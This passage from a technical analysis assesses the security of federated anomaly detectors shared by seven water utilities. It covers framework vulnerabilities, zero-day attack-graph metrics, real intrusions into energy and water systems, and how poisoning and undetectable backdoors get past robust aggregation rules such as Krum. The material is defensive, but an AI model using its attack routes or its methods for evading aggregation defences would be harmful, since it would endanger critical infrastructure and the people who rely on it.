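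For the utilities, a test result with 95% confidence would use up roughly the whole allowance for doubt. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99.3% confidence takes about 5,000 demands without a failure, instead of 3,000, and judgements about future attackers will hardly ever justify that much confidence. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on the structure of the argument, and that several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better. They found the numbers hard to estimate, but trying to estimate them improved the argument. That seems the right use for the numbers, since a utility that cannot say whether it is 90% or 99% sure about its contractor learns that it needs to examine the contractor more closely.

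The method can only record defeaters that someone has thought of. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to have blind spots about their own systems, so they recommend outside reviewers whose task is to find flaws. A reviewer who asks who logs in to the training computers, and from where, would find the contractor's program in an afternoon, but no reviewer can guarantee that there is nothing else to find.

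Defenders of assurance can fairly reply that they promised only justified confidence within stated limits, and that a test should not be criticized for omitting what it was not designed to cover. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that an analysis which reveals weak grounds for confidence before deployment is doing its job. They also denied having set any universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

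The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of safety, but only if the claim is stated with its limits, which are easily lost between an engineer's report and a manager's decision. For the seven utilities, it is true that "the detector passed all tests." It is also true, and more informative, that this version of the model misses at most about one episode in twenty, with 95% confidence, if future episodes resemble those of two mild winters and nobody has tampered with the training data. A manager who reads only the first statement might cancel the night shift without knowing about these conditions.

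## Attack paths through vulnerabilities nobody has found yet

Suppose the utilities' aggregator ran NVIDIA FLARE, a software framework for federated learning, and specialists tested it in March 2026. Checking the installed version against every public list of known flaws would not have revealed the three that NVIDIA published on 28 April. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists version 2.7.2 as the release that fixes all three. These flaws were already in the software during the test, but they would not have made a report of "no known vulnerabilities" false.

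### Entry points that federated learning adds

A plant that joins a federation installs new software, opens a new connection and starts accepting files that others have produced. Researchers have already found serious flaws in each of these areas. Public advisories rate these flaws from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical.

The training software at a site may run code that somebody else wrote. PySyft, for example, is a framework that lets outsiders submit programs to run on data that stay with their owner. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PySyft server-side arbitrary Python execution after code approval* (2026), versions up to 0.9.5 did not adequately check or confine submitted code. A user with few rights could submit a program and, once somebody approved it, execute arbitrary code on the server. The vulnerability has a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10. Human approval is a weak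 safeguard because harmful code can look like an ordinary training script.

The update then travels to the aggregator as bytes, which the receiving program turns back into objects such as arrays of numbers. This step, *deserialisation*, is dangerous if the bytes can also control what the program does while it rebuilds the objects, because the sender may then be able to run code on the receiving machine. *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports a deserialisation flaw in the message server of FedML, another federated-learning framework. The finder contacted the supplier early but received no reply. Encrypting the connection does not protect against a hostile member, because that member's messages are encrypted like everyone else's.

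One of the three FLARE flaws is also a deserialisation flaw and could affect the aggregator itself. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) places it in FOBS, the component that encodes and decodes FLARE's messages, and rates it 8.8. An attacker needs network access and an account with low privileges, which an intruder at any member site would probably have. FLARE had another deserialisation flaw in 2022, rated 9.8. The notes on its fix in the GitHub Advisory Database refer users to FOBS for the types of object they may send, so the 2026 flaw is in a component that was part of the 2022 fix.

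Each site also loads the global model from a file. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, has a loading mode meant to accept only a model's parameters, and its documentation described this mode as safe. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* reports that a model file could run code even in that mode, so a utility that had followed the documentation would still have been vulnerable.

Frameworks also inherit flaws from the libraries they contain. Safety's *CVE-2023-30861* (2023) notes that FLARE had to update Flask, a library for building web pages, to get a security fix. An engineer who lists the utilities' software from purchase records would not find Flask.

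Finally, NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) describes an authorisation bypass in FLARE's Dashboard, which is used to manage accounts. An attacker needs no account to exploit it and could gain higher privileges, alter data or run code. Its severity is rated 9.8. This is the closest documented parallel to the contractor's position at E, F and G, since whoever controls the accounts can decide who counts as a legitimate participant. The contractor's remote-access program is not federated-learning software, so an inventory of the framework would omit it.

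The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment to both of these FLARE entries on 29 April and recorded no exploitation. The advisories show that federated-learning software contains serious flaws, but they are not evidence that anyone has used those flaws to attack a federation.

### What an intruder could read at the aggregator

An intruder who controls the aggregator can also learn about the plants from their updates. To measure how much the updates reveal, Imperatrice and Romano plan to use *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular record was part of the training data. For a water utility, that record might come from a night when the main pump was out of service. The technique they chose uses all participants' updates together, which only the aggregator can do.

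Imperatrice and Romano assume an "honest-but-curious" aggregator, which follows the protocol but analyses the updates it receives. They describe this as a realistic lower bound. A hostile intruder would see the same updates and could also change the model. They warn that knowledge of maintenance conditions or process anomalies could help someone prepare a physical attack.

*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the combined update. It would remove most of this exposure, but Imperatrice and Romano expect its computing demands to limit its use in OT. They have not yet measured any leakage. Their testbed uses FLARE, and their auditing program runs beside the aggregator and captures updates before the aggregator averages them. A utility that installed such a program permanently would add another component with access to every site's contribution.

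### Attack graphs

Analysts use an *attack graph* to find out whether an intruder can get from one flaw to the next, which a list of flaws does not show. Jamieson et al. search such a graph for routes to a hazardous action. The graph consists of conditions and exploits. A condition is a fact, such as "G can connect to the aggregator" or "the attacker can run programs at G". An exploit is a step that uses a vulnerability. Arrows lead into each exploit from the conditions it requires and out of it to the conditions it creates. Software can build the graph from a network map and a vulnerability scan.

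A conventional attack graph contains only known vulnerabilities, so it may show no route once the owner has fixed them all. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, use a small network to show why this is a problem. A web server accepts remote logins through a program called SSH. Behind it is an internal computer, also running SSH, which outsiders cannot contact directly. Neither machine has a known flaw. The administrator can let anyone on the internet try to log in to the web server, or accept logins only from listed addresses. The two settings look equally secure in a conventional graph, so the administrator would choose the simpler one.

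They are not equally secure against unknown flaws. If anyone may try to log in, an attacker can use a single unknown flaw in SSH to get into the web server and then into the internal computer. With the list of permitted addresses, the attacker needs two different flaws, for example one in the web software and one in SSH.

### The k-zero-day metric

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed measuring this difference by counting how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need, since nobody can say which ones are likely to exist. To draw exploits for unknown flaws, they assume that every remotely accessible service has such a flaw. An attacker can exploit it only if the service exists, the attacker's current machine can connect to the service, and the attacker already has some privilege on that machine. Exploiting the flaw gives the attacker the privileges under which the service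 runs. A second type of assumed flaw lets an attacker who is already on a machine gain higher privileges there.

Let $a$ be the asset, $\mathrm{seq}(a)$ the set of attack sequences that lead to it and $E_0$ the set of assumed zero-day exploits. Then

$$k(a)=\min_{q\in \mathrm{seq}(a)}\ \max\{|F| : F\subseteq q\cap E_0,\ \text{all exploits in } F \text{ are distinct}\}$$

The inner part counts the distinct unknown flaws in one sequence, and the outer part selects the sequence with the lowest count. Two exploits count as one if they use the same flaw, even on different machines. They also count as one if nothing isolates a service from the rest of its machine, so that breaking into the service immediately gives control of the whole machine. If $k=2$, an attacker with only one unknown flaw cannot reach the asset by any route in the graph.

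The algorithm computes $k$ by working backwards from the asset. It replaces each condition with the exploits that could create it, then adds the conditions those exploits need, until only exploits and initial facts remain. This produces a list of sets of exploits, each sufficient to reach the asset. $k$ is the smallest number of distinct flaws in any of these sets.

The number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Wang and colleagues prove that finding $k$ is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast for all graphs. Checking whether $k$ reaches a fixed threshold is much easier. With 200 possible flaws, an analyst who wants to know whether an attacker needs at least three has to try the 20,101 combinations of up to two flaws, compared with about $10^{60}$ combinations of any size.

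A fast method also exists for networks in which attackers mostly use machines as stepping stones and the same flaw rarely recurs far away. Federations often violate the second condition because distant sites run the same framework. An exact calculation is still feasible for the small graph of seven utilities, but a federation of several hundred sites might be limited to the threshold check.

### Two routes to utility A

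In the example, the asset is control of the training computer at A. This computer also runs the detector, so anyone who controls it can silence the alarm. The attacker starts on the internet. The direct route goes through A's outer firewall, the gateway of the guarded intermediate zone and a remote service on the training computer. Each runs different software, so the attacker needs three unknown flaws.

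The other route starts at G, where the attacker logs in to the training computer with a stolen password for the contractor's remote-access program. This step requires no unknown flaw. The attacker then takes control of the aggregator by sending it a message from G that exploits a flaw in its framework. From the aggregator, the attacker sends A a message that exploits a flaw in A's framework. A's firewall and gateway do not stop this message, because it arrives over the connection that A opened for training.

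| Route to the training computer at A | Where the unknown flaws are | Flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct from the internet | Firewall, gateway, remote service | 3 |
| Through G, with different frameworks at the aggregator and A | Aggregator's framework, A's framework | 2 |
| Through G, with the same framework at both | Shared framework | 1 |

If the aggregator and A share a framework and the same flaw works at both, $k$ for A has fallen from three to one since A joined the federation, although A's own defences have not changed. An attacker could have used the FOBS flaw for the first step, from G to the aggregator. NVIDIA does not state whether a hostile aggregator could also have used it against a site, so the one-flaw route is plausible but not demonstrated.

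The calculation also shows which improvements would help. Replacing the framework at E, F and G would add variety without changing $k$ for A, because the route needs a flaw only at the aggregator and at A. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' example with three web servers, giving each server different software had no effect because the attacker needed to break into only one. Using different frameworks at the aggregator and A would raise $k$ to two. Requiring a hardware key as well as a password for the contractor's program would do the same, because the attacker would then need an unknown flaw to get into G. The hardware key is probably cheaper and also protects all the other members.

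Other measures can reduce security. Wang and colleagues compare three positions for a backup server, where the attacker has to take over both the original and the backup. $k$ stays at two in one position and rises to three in another. In the third it falls to one, because the administrator had to open a connection from the backup to the original. The utilities should calculate $k$ for the planned position before they add a standby aggregator.

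### What the number leaves out

Analysts who relied on the utilities' network drawing, which omits the contractor's program, would think that G is as well protected as A. They would count three flaws to get into G and at least one more to continue to A. If two further barriers protect the aggregator from the internet, so that entering there also takes at least three flaws, the analysts would report $k=3$, which is correct for the network as drawn.

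The graph used by Wang and colleagues should include connections that a firewall currently blocks, because a flaw in the firewall could open them. They warn that network maps and scans usually do not reveal hidden or disabled services, so somebody has to examine how each machine is configured. Albanese, Jajodia and two colleagues also list the need for a complete attack graph among the metric's limitations in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. Three of the four also worked on the original metric.

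An attack can also harm the asset without exploiting any software flaw. Suppose the utilities define the asset as a working alarm at A. The intruder at G can alter the training data there, and normal federated training then carries the effect to A. If the utilities' other protections do not stop the corrupted update, $k$ is zero. The metric covers break-ins over a network to a vulnerable service. Wang and colleagues give a program that activates at a set time as an example of an attack outside its scope. They can represent an infected USB stick or a dishonest employee by assuming that the attacker already has access to a machine. If they assumed this for every machine, no network would be safe against even one flaw, and the metric would be no use for choosing between designs.

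A count also treats all flaws as equally hard to obtain, although some operating systems are more secure than others, and it considers only the route that needs the fewest flaws. If an attacker has a 10% chance of holding a usable flaw in any given component, independently of the others, a route that needs two flaws is open with a probability of 1%. With ten such routes that share no components, the chance that at least one is open is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. That is close to the 10% chance for a single route that needs one flaw, yet $k$ is two whether there is one two-flaw route or ten.

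Wang and colleagues had not tested the metric in the field. A proper test would need data on real attacks and full details of the networks attacked, and they found no dataset with both. The metric is therefore best used to compare designs of the same system, because many of its errors affect both designs equally. The evidence does not support citing $k=3$ as a measure of safety in an assurance case.

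### Learning the risky routes from data

Networks change faster than analysts redraw graphs. To address this, *Pro-ZD* (Basta, Ben Hmida and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for company networks that is intended to reduce zero-day threats without identifying the flaws. An attacker who cannot connect to a machine cannot exploit a flaw in it over the network, whether or not anybody knows about the flaw. The system therefore looks for risky connections and changes firewall rules to block them.

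It uses a *graph neural network*, a model that learns from items and the connections between them. The model estimates the shortest route from a possible entry point to a critical machine, with each connection weighted by risk. A scale from 0 to 7 rates how critical each machine is, with the highest level for critical data. Because the model learns general patterns of connection, it can assess a changed network without anyone rebuilding the attack graph. Basta and colleagues report an average precision in finding weighted routes of above 85% when they train and test in the same setting, and above 75% on unfamiliar networks, compared with 63% and 21% for an earlier model. Their complete system identified high-risk connections with an average accuracy above 95%.

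Administrators at the participating organisations decided which connections counted as high-risk, so the 95% figure measures agreement with their judgement, not how many attacks the system would have prevented. The model also cannot assess a connection that is missing from its data, so it could miss the contractor's program just as the analysts did.

*Pro-ZD* checks connections against rules about which kinds of machine may communicate, and it concentrates on those that break the rules. The federation cannot work without the connection between A and the aggregator, so the rules would permit it. The system might therefore give a low rating to the connection on which the easiest attack route depends. Automatic changes to firewall rules would also need great care in a plant, because they could block a message that a pump controller needs.

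### The supply of zero-days

The protection from $k=2$ or $k=3$ depends on how easily attackers can obtain unknown flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years after the initial discovery. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities. At that rate, an attacker could build a stock and keep most of it for years. The collection came from one group of researchers, so other stocks may have aged differently.

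Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These worldwide totals include only detected cases, so a flaw used quietly against one water utility might never appear in them. Some attackers hold several zero-days at once. Wang and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, which used four zero-day exploits to spread, so a $k$ of three would not have been enough against its makers.

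AI systems have since made it faster to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Most still had no fix, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check the total. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over completely. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. This result matters for attack graphs because the model had to connect the steps into a route as well as carry out each one.

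Faster discovery does not change $k$, which depends only on the graph, but it changes what a given $k$ is worth. Return to the attacker with a 10% chance of holding a usable flaw in each component, and suppose that AI raises this to 30%:

| Flaws needed | Chance at 10% each | Chance at 30% each | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3 times |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 9 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 27 times |

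The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the flaws are independent and equally easy to find. The designs that looked safest lose the most in relative terms, although they remain safer than the others. Wang and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested requiring a larger $k$ if more zero-days are available. The utilities should therefore record the assumed discovery rate next to the number in their assurance case and recalculate when that rate changes.

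Defenders can use the same AI systems, and if a supplier finds and fixes a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it against plants that install the fix. The benefit depends on how quickly each plant installs it. If suppliers publish two fixes a year for the framework and a utility installs updates every six months, each flaw remains open for an average of three months after its fix is published. The utility then has an average of 0.5 published but unfixed flaws at any time. If discovery triples and suppliers publish six fixes a year, the average rises to 1.5. With monthly updates it falls to 0.25, lower than before discovery accelerated.

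Publishing a flaw increases the risk to a plant that delays updating. Suppose the flaw in the example where one shared flaw was enough is the one NVIDIA published in April. Before then, the attacker at G had to discover or buy it. Afterwards, anyone could read about it, and $k$ for A fell to zero until somebody installed the new version. The joint service company could have raised $k$ back to one by updating only the aggregator, which does not require any plant to stop.

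The utilities must also recheck their test evidence for each update, which takes time. Taking three months to approve an update is sensible for a stable control system, but it leaves a utility exposed when fixes arrive every two months. The utilities can update the training software more often if they keep it separate from pump control and can switch it off without affecting the water supply.

### Attacks that needed no zero-day

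Several attackers have broken into energy and water systems without using unknown vulnerabilities. On 29 December 2025, a coordinated attack hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heating plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, published a report on the attack the following month. At the farms, the attackers entered through firewalls whose remote-access login required no second factor. They then used default passwords to get into equipment and damaged it by erasing files or installing corrupted firmware. The farms lost communication with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and the heating plant kept supplying heat.

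A route that depends on default passwords has a $k$ of zero. CERT Polska also pointed out that operators in the sector often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. If the contractor did the same, an attacker would get E, F and G together.

In May 2023, attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies through their Zyxel firewalls, according to SektorCERT, the cybersecurity centre for Denmark's critical sectors. The first wave, on 11 May, compromised 11 companies through a flaw for which Zyxel had published a fix on 25 April. SektorCERT suspected that a later wave used two flaws that Zyxel had not yet announced. If so, the same kind of firewall first gave attackers a route with a $k$ of zero into companies that had not updated, and later a route that even an updated company could not close with a fix.

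In the United States, the intrusions into Unitronics controllers at water authorities in late 2023 were closer to the Polish case. CISA attributed them to poor password security and controllers exposed to the internet. Changing the password and disconnecting the controller from the internet would have helped those utilities more than any calculation about future zero-days.

These cases are a reason to deal with passwords and published flaws first, because an attacker who can log in doesn't need a zero-day. They do not show that zero-days are rare in attacks on plants, since an intrusion through an unknown flaw is harder to detect and investigators may never find out how it began. The order of work also depends on who is responsible for it. Some of the Danish companies had assumed their supplier was installing the firewall updates. E, F and G could easily make the same assumption about their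 contractor unless the contract specifies who updates the training computers and how soon after a fix is released.

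## Corrupted updates and the assumptions behind robust aggregation

An intruder at utility G can silence the alarm at utility A by corrupting the updates G sends to the shared model. The usual defence is *robust aggregation*, which combines updates by a rule meant to tolerate a limited number of corrupted ones. Every such rule relies on assumptions about how many sites are corrupted and how similar the uncorrupted ones are.

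### How poisoning blinds a detector

The intruder can corrupt either G's data or its update. In *data poisoning*, the intruder alters the readings, and the normal training software computes a corrupted update from them. This requires only write access to the sensor archive or to a meter. In *model poisoning*, the intruder changes the update itself before G sends it. This allows more precise changes to the update but requires control of the training program.

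Some attackers only want to make the model worse. The utilities would probably notice this, because the replay of their 60 recorded episodes would start to fail. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still works on ordinary readings. The detector in the example is easy to mislead this way. If the training data present a certain kind of overflow as normal, the model learns to reproduce that overflow with little error, so the alarm doesn't sound.

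Nijsse and colleagues measured this effect on data from a small water treatment plant. Three of ten simulated sites mixed recordings of real attacks into a quarter of their training data. Over 20 runs, the detector flagged an average of 19.8% of the readings from those attacks without the corrupted sites, and 13.3% when they were included under plain averaging. The overall F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, stayed at 0.77, so a utility that checked only that score would have accepted the poisoned model.

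### Averages, medians and Krum

For a single model parameter, the seven honest updates might be 0.10 from A, 0.12 from B, 0.08 from C, 0.11 from D, 0.09 from E and 0.10 each from F and G. Federated averaging, weighted by each site's share of the data, gives 0.101. If G sends 10 instead, the average rises to 0.794, although G holds only 7% of the data. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proved that no fixed weighted average can tolerate even one corrupted participant.

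The *median* is the middle value once the aggregator has sorted the updates. It stays at 0.10 whether G sends 0.10, 10 or a million. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and a related rule, the *trimmed mean*. For the trimmed mean, the aggregator does the following for each parameter:

1. It sorts the values from all sites.
2. It discards the $b$ highest and the $b$ lowest.
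3. It averages the rest.

The rule works if $b$ is at least the number of corrupted sites. With seven sites and $b=2$, three values remain.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed *Krum*, which compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For $n$ sites of which at most $f$ are corrupt, the aggregator proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
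3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Krum needs $n \ge 2f+3$ sites to tolerate $f$ corrupted ones, so seven sites can tolerate two. With these settings, it scores each update by its distance to its three nearest neighbours. If two sites are corrupted, at least two of a corrupted update's three neighbours are honest, so it can score well only by staying close to them. If three sites are corrupted, two of those neighbours can also be corrupted, and the update needs to stay close to only one honest neighbour.

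The table shows what each rule does to the one parameter:

| Updates | Federated averaging | Median | Trimmed mean ($b=2$) | Krum ($f=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven honest | 0.101 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| G sends 10 | 0.794 | 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.10 |
| E, F and G send 10 | 2.577 | 0.12 | 3.41 | 0.10 |
| E, F and G send 0.14 | 0.112 | 0.12 | 0.123 | 0.14 |

The trimmed mean fails badly against three extreme values because it can discard only two of them. Krum rejects the extreme values but selects the modest one, 0.14, which is higher than any honest update. The median stays within the honest range in every row, although three corrupted sites can push it to the top of that range. Even a shift as small as 0.10 to 0.14 can do harm, because the attacker can repeat it in every round and in thousands of parameters.

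Robust rules also have drawbacks when nobody attacks. The median gives site A, which has 30% of the data, no more influence than site G. Krum uses one site's update and discards the other six. In the experiments by Nijsse and colleagues, Krum never selected a poisoned update, yet detection of the targeted attacks still fell by 9.2 percentage points, because each round depended on whichever honest site Krum chose.

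### Three sites and one contractor

Suppose the utilities adopt Krum and write in their assurance case that the federation tolerates two corrupted sites. How likely is a third? Assume a 5% chance that an attacker corrupts any given site in a year, independently of the others. This figure and those that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The chance that three or more of the seven fall is

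$$P(X\ge 3)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{7}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,7-j}\approx 0.0038$$

or about 0.4%. Now add a 2% chance that an attacker finds an unknown flaw in the contractor's remote-access program and takes E, F and G together. The total becomes

$$0.02+0.98\times 0.0038\approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4%, six times as much. More than four fifths of the risk now comes from the shared flaw, which the first calculation left out. This changes which improvements are worth paying for:

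| Change to the federation | Chance that the rule's limit is exceeded in a year |
|---|---|
| None: Krum, seven sites | 2.4% |
| Halve the individual risk at every site, to 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Halve the chance of the shared flaw, to 1% | 1.4% |
| Add two sites that do not use the contractor, so that Krum tolerates three | 0.6% |
| Replace Krum with the median, which tolerates any minority | 0.4% |

Improving security at all seven utilities achieves less than improving it at one contractor. Adding two sites helps more, but the benefit disappears if the contractor serves them too. Using the median requires neither change. Because four honest sites outnumber three corrupted ones, it keeps each parameter between the lowest and highest honest values, but it guarantees nothing more. If those values differ widely, the attacker can still shift the result considerably.

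*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) makes larger claims. It reports 96.8% accuracy in detecting intrusions and resistance to as many as 40% corrupted participants, and it recommends the framework for energy grids. The tests used public collections of computer-network traffic, so they provide little evidence about how the framework would perform with pumps and valves. Even if the 40% limit held for water utilities, three corrupted sites out of seven (43%) would exceed it.

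### Why differing plants leave room for an attacker

Suppose the honest updates in the table above were ten times as far apart, with A at 0.10, B at 0.30, C at −0.10 and D at 0.20. The same three colluding sites could then get Krum to adopt a common value of almost 0.60, rather than almost 0.15. The honest sites disagree more, so a corrupted update no longer looks unusual.

Nijsse and colleagues point out that plants differ in equipment, set-points and daily cycles, which scatters honest updates so widely that a corrupted one can go unnoticed among them. At the seven utilities, G might fill its hilltop reservoir at night while A pumps around the clock. G's honest update could then be the most unusual of all, and a rule that discards outliers would discard it in every round. The shared model would never learn how G works, so it could lose accuracy even without an attacker.

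Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that no aggregation rule can avoid this problem. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of corrupted sites and $f$ the model's average error on the honest sites' data. The gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and it is zero at the best model. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared difference between one honest site's gradient and the mean of them all, a measure of how much the sites differ. For any rule there are cases in which

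$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \;\ge\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

for the model $x$ that training produces, where $c$ is a constant. More rounds and more data do not lower this limit.

For example, suppose the best value of a parameter is 0 for the data at six utilities, while G reports a best value of 1 for its own data. If G is honest, the best common value is 1/7, or about 0.14, with all sites weighted equally. If G is corrupt, the best value is 0. The aggregator receives the same seven updates in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them.

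The limit disappears only if no site is corrupted or all honest sites are alike. It triples when the number of corrupted sites rises from one to three, so the contractor matters here too. However, the limit gives only an order of magnitude, and the utilities cannot convert it into a number of missed alarms.

Karimireddy and colleagues also offered a partial remedy. The aggregator puts the sites into small random groups, averages the updates in each group and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates. This suits large federations better than small ones. If seven sites are put into groups of two, with one site left alone, two corrupted sites can spoil half of the four groups.

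### Attacks designed to pass the defence

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can design an update to satisfy it. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that many small changes, each within the normal spread of honest updates, can add up to serious damage. With 20% of the participants corrupt, they reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50% despite defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean. They also planted backdoors that left ordinary accuracy intact. The honest participants in these experiments had similar data, the condition under which these defences work best.

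Hongyi Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, studied backdoors that apply to rare but genuine inputs. Few honest sites hold such inputs, so their training does little to correct what the attacker has taught the model. In a water network, such an input might be the flow pattern when a utility opens an emergency connection to its neighbour, which happens once every few years. The researchers got these backdoors past several robust aggregation rules. They also warned that tightening the rules can exclude honest participants whose data are unusual, which is the problem G has with its reservoir.

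A defence can even help an attacker who has prepared for it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, trained a classifier of clothing photographs across 100 participants and attacked it with a backdoor designed to defeat Krum. They did this once with similar data everywhere and once with only half of the clothing categories at each participant. The table gives the share of inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the finished model misclassified as intended:

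| Aggregation rule | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Median | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Krum | 97.8% | 99.5% |

Every rule did worse when the participants' data differed. Plain averaging did best, because it dilutes each update, whereas Krum adopts a single update whole. But averaging was still vulnerable to a second attack, which tampered with the values in the training program instead of redirecting it. When the participants' data was similar, that attack's backdoor worked against averaging 57.8% of the time. How the rules rank depends on the attack, so a test against one attack is a poor basis for choosing a rule.

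### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspection

If a backdoor gets past the aggregator, the utilities may be unable to find it in the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detection is sometimes impossible. Their first construction uses digital signatures, the technique that protects software downloads. The altered model changes its answer only when an input carries a valid hidden signature. Someone without the signing key who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original.

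The second construction hides the alteration from an inspector who can read all the parameters and the training data. It applies to certain simple types of model that start from random features, and it relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard. An inspector who could distinguish the altered model from a clean one could also solve that problem.

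Both proofs concern an attacker who trains the entire model, such as a company that sells training as a service. They do not show that a single corrupted site in a federation can plant this kind of backdoor, since the other sites' updates keep changing the model. For the seven utilities, the proofs apply most directly to an intruder who controls the aggregator or to the supplier of the initial model. They also mean that a report that specialists examined the model and found no backdoor cannot, in general, support a claim in the assurance case that there is none.

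*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defender runs the suspect model on several randomised inputs instead of the real one and combines the answers, so the attacker's trigger never reaches the model intact. This requires the correct answers to follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear one, for the defender to work out the answer for the real input from the randomised ones.

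The level of a tank follows a linear pattern, but a utility can calculate the expected level directly and does not need a neural network for it. The utilities want the shared model for patterns that nobody can write down, such as the behaviour of a worn pump. It is not known whether those patterns are simple enough for this method.

### Evidence that the threat is smaller in practice

Most attack experiments give the attacker generous conditions, but two studies examine attacks without them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) covers federations with many thousands or millions of devices, like those that train mobile phone keyboards. An attacker there can realistically control well under 1% of the participants, and the server picks only a small random sample of participants for each round. Under these conditions, simple defences that need little computation,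 such as a limit on the size of each update, made the models highly robust. This was an important correction at the time, because earlier research often assumed that the attacker controlled 20% or more of the participants.

The newer study, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated 100 participants, with an attacker controlling between 1% and 10% of them. The participants differed in their data, computing power and connections. In each round, the server randomly selected ten participants and combined their updates by plain averaging, without any defence. The researchers judged each backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of the training rounds, how much that success fluctuated, and how much the attack reduced ordinary accuracy.

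Backdoors that looked almost unbeatable in idealised tests worked inconsistently. On hospital records, three of the attacks stayed weak at every level of corruption, while the rare-input attack from *Attack of the Tails* remained effective. On purchase data, another attack succeeded at one level of corruption but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the literature overstates the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. They left out their results on untargeted attacks because these were incomplete.

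Random selection of participants provides much of the protection in both studies. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 participants to be 99% certain of having at least four selected in a round. A single corrupted participant has only a one in 100,000 chance of being selected in five given rounds in a row. The seven utilities have no such protection, because the aggregator waits for every site in every round, so one corrupted utility makes up 14% of the participants each time. An attacker needs only one contractor's password to attack this federation, compared with thousands of devices on a phone network.

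Shejwalkar and colleagues considered federations of a few organisations but regarded tampering with their training software as unrealistic, because companies sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. That may be true of large banks, but it is a weak assumption for E, F and G, which have no security staff of their own.

The two studies also found that poisoning is less reliable than its best results suggest, and this finding probably does carry over to federations with a few large sites. In the experiments by Nijsse and colleagues, three of ten sites were corrupt and took part in every round, yet under plain averaging the attack reduced detection by at least one percentage point in only 11 of 20 runs. The average loss in those runs was 11.7 points. On data from a second test plant, the same attack never reduced detection by a full point. Neither an attacker nor the utilities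 could therefore be sure whether an attack would work, and the utilities could not easily tell afterwards whether it had.

Few operators have software that includes robust aggregation. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three include a robust rule such as Krum.

### Checking training data against physics

Aggregation rules see only updates. Nijsse and colleagues propose to check the data before training, using physical relations that fabricated readings tend to break. Their method has three steps:

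1. From a record of normal operation, software derives relations of two kinds. One links a pump or valve to the flow behind it: a running pump delivers roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump delivers none. The other is the balance of each tank, as in the equation for utility B.
2. The software sets a tolerance for each relation, 1.5 times the deviation that 99.9% of normal readings stay below.
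3. In each round, the aggregator accepts a site's update only if no more than 1% of the rows in its training data break a relation.

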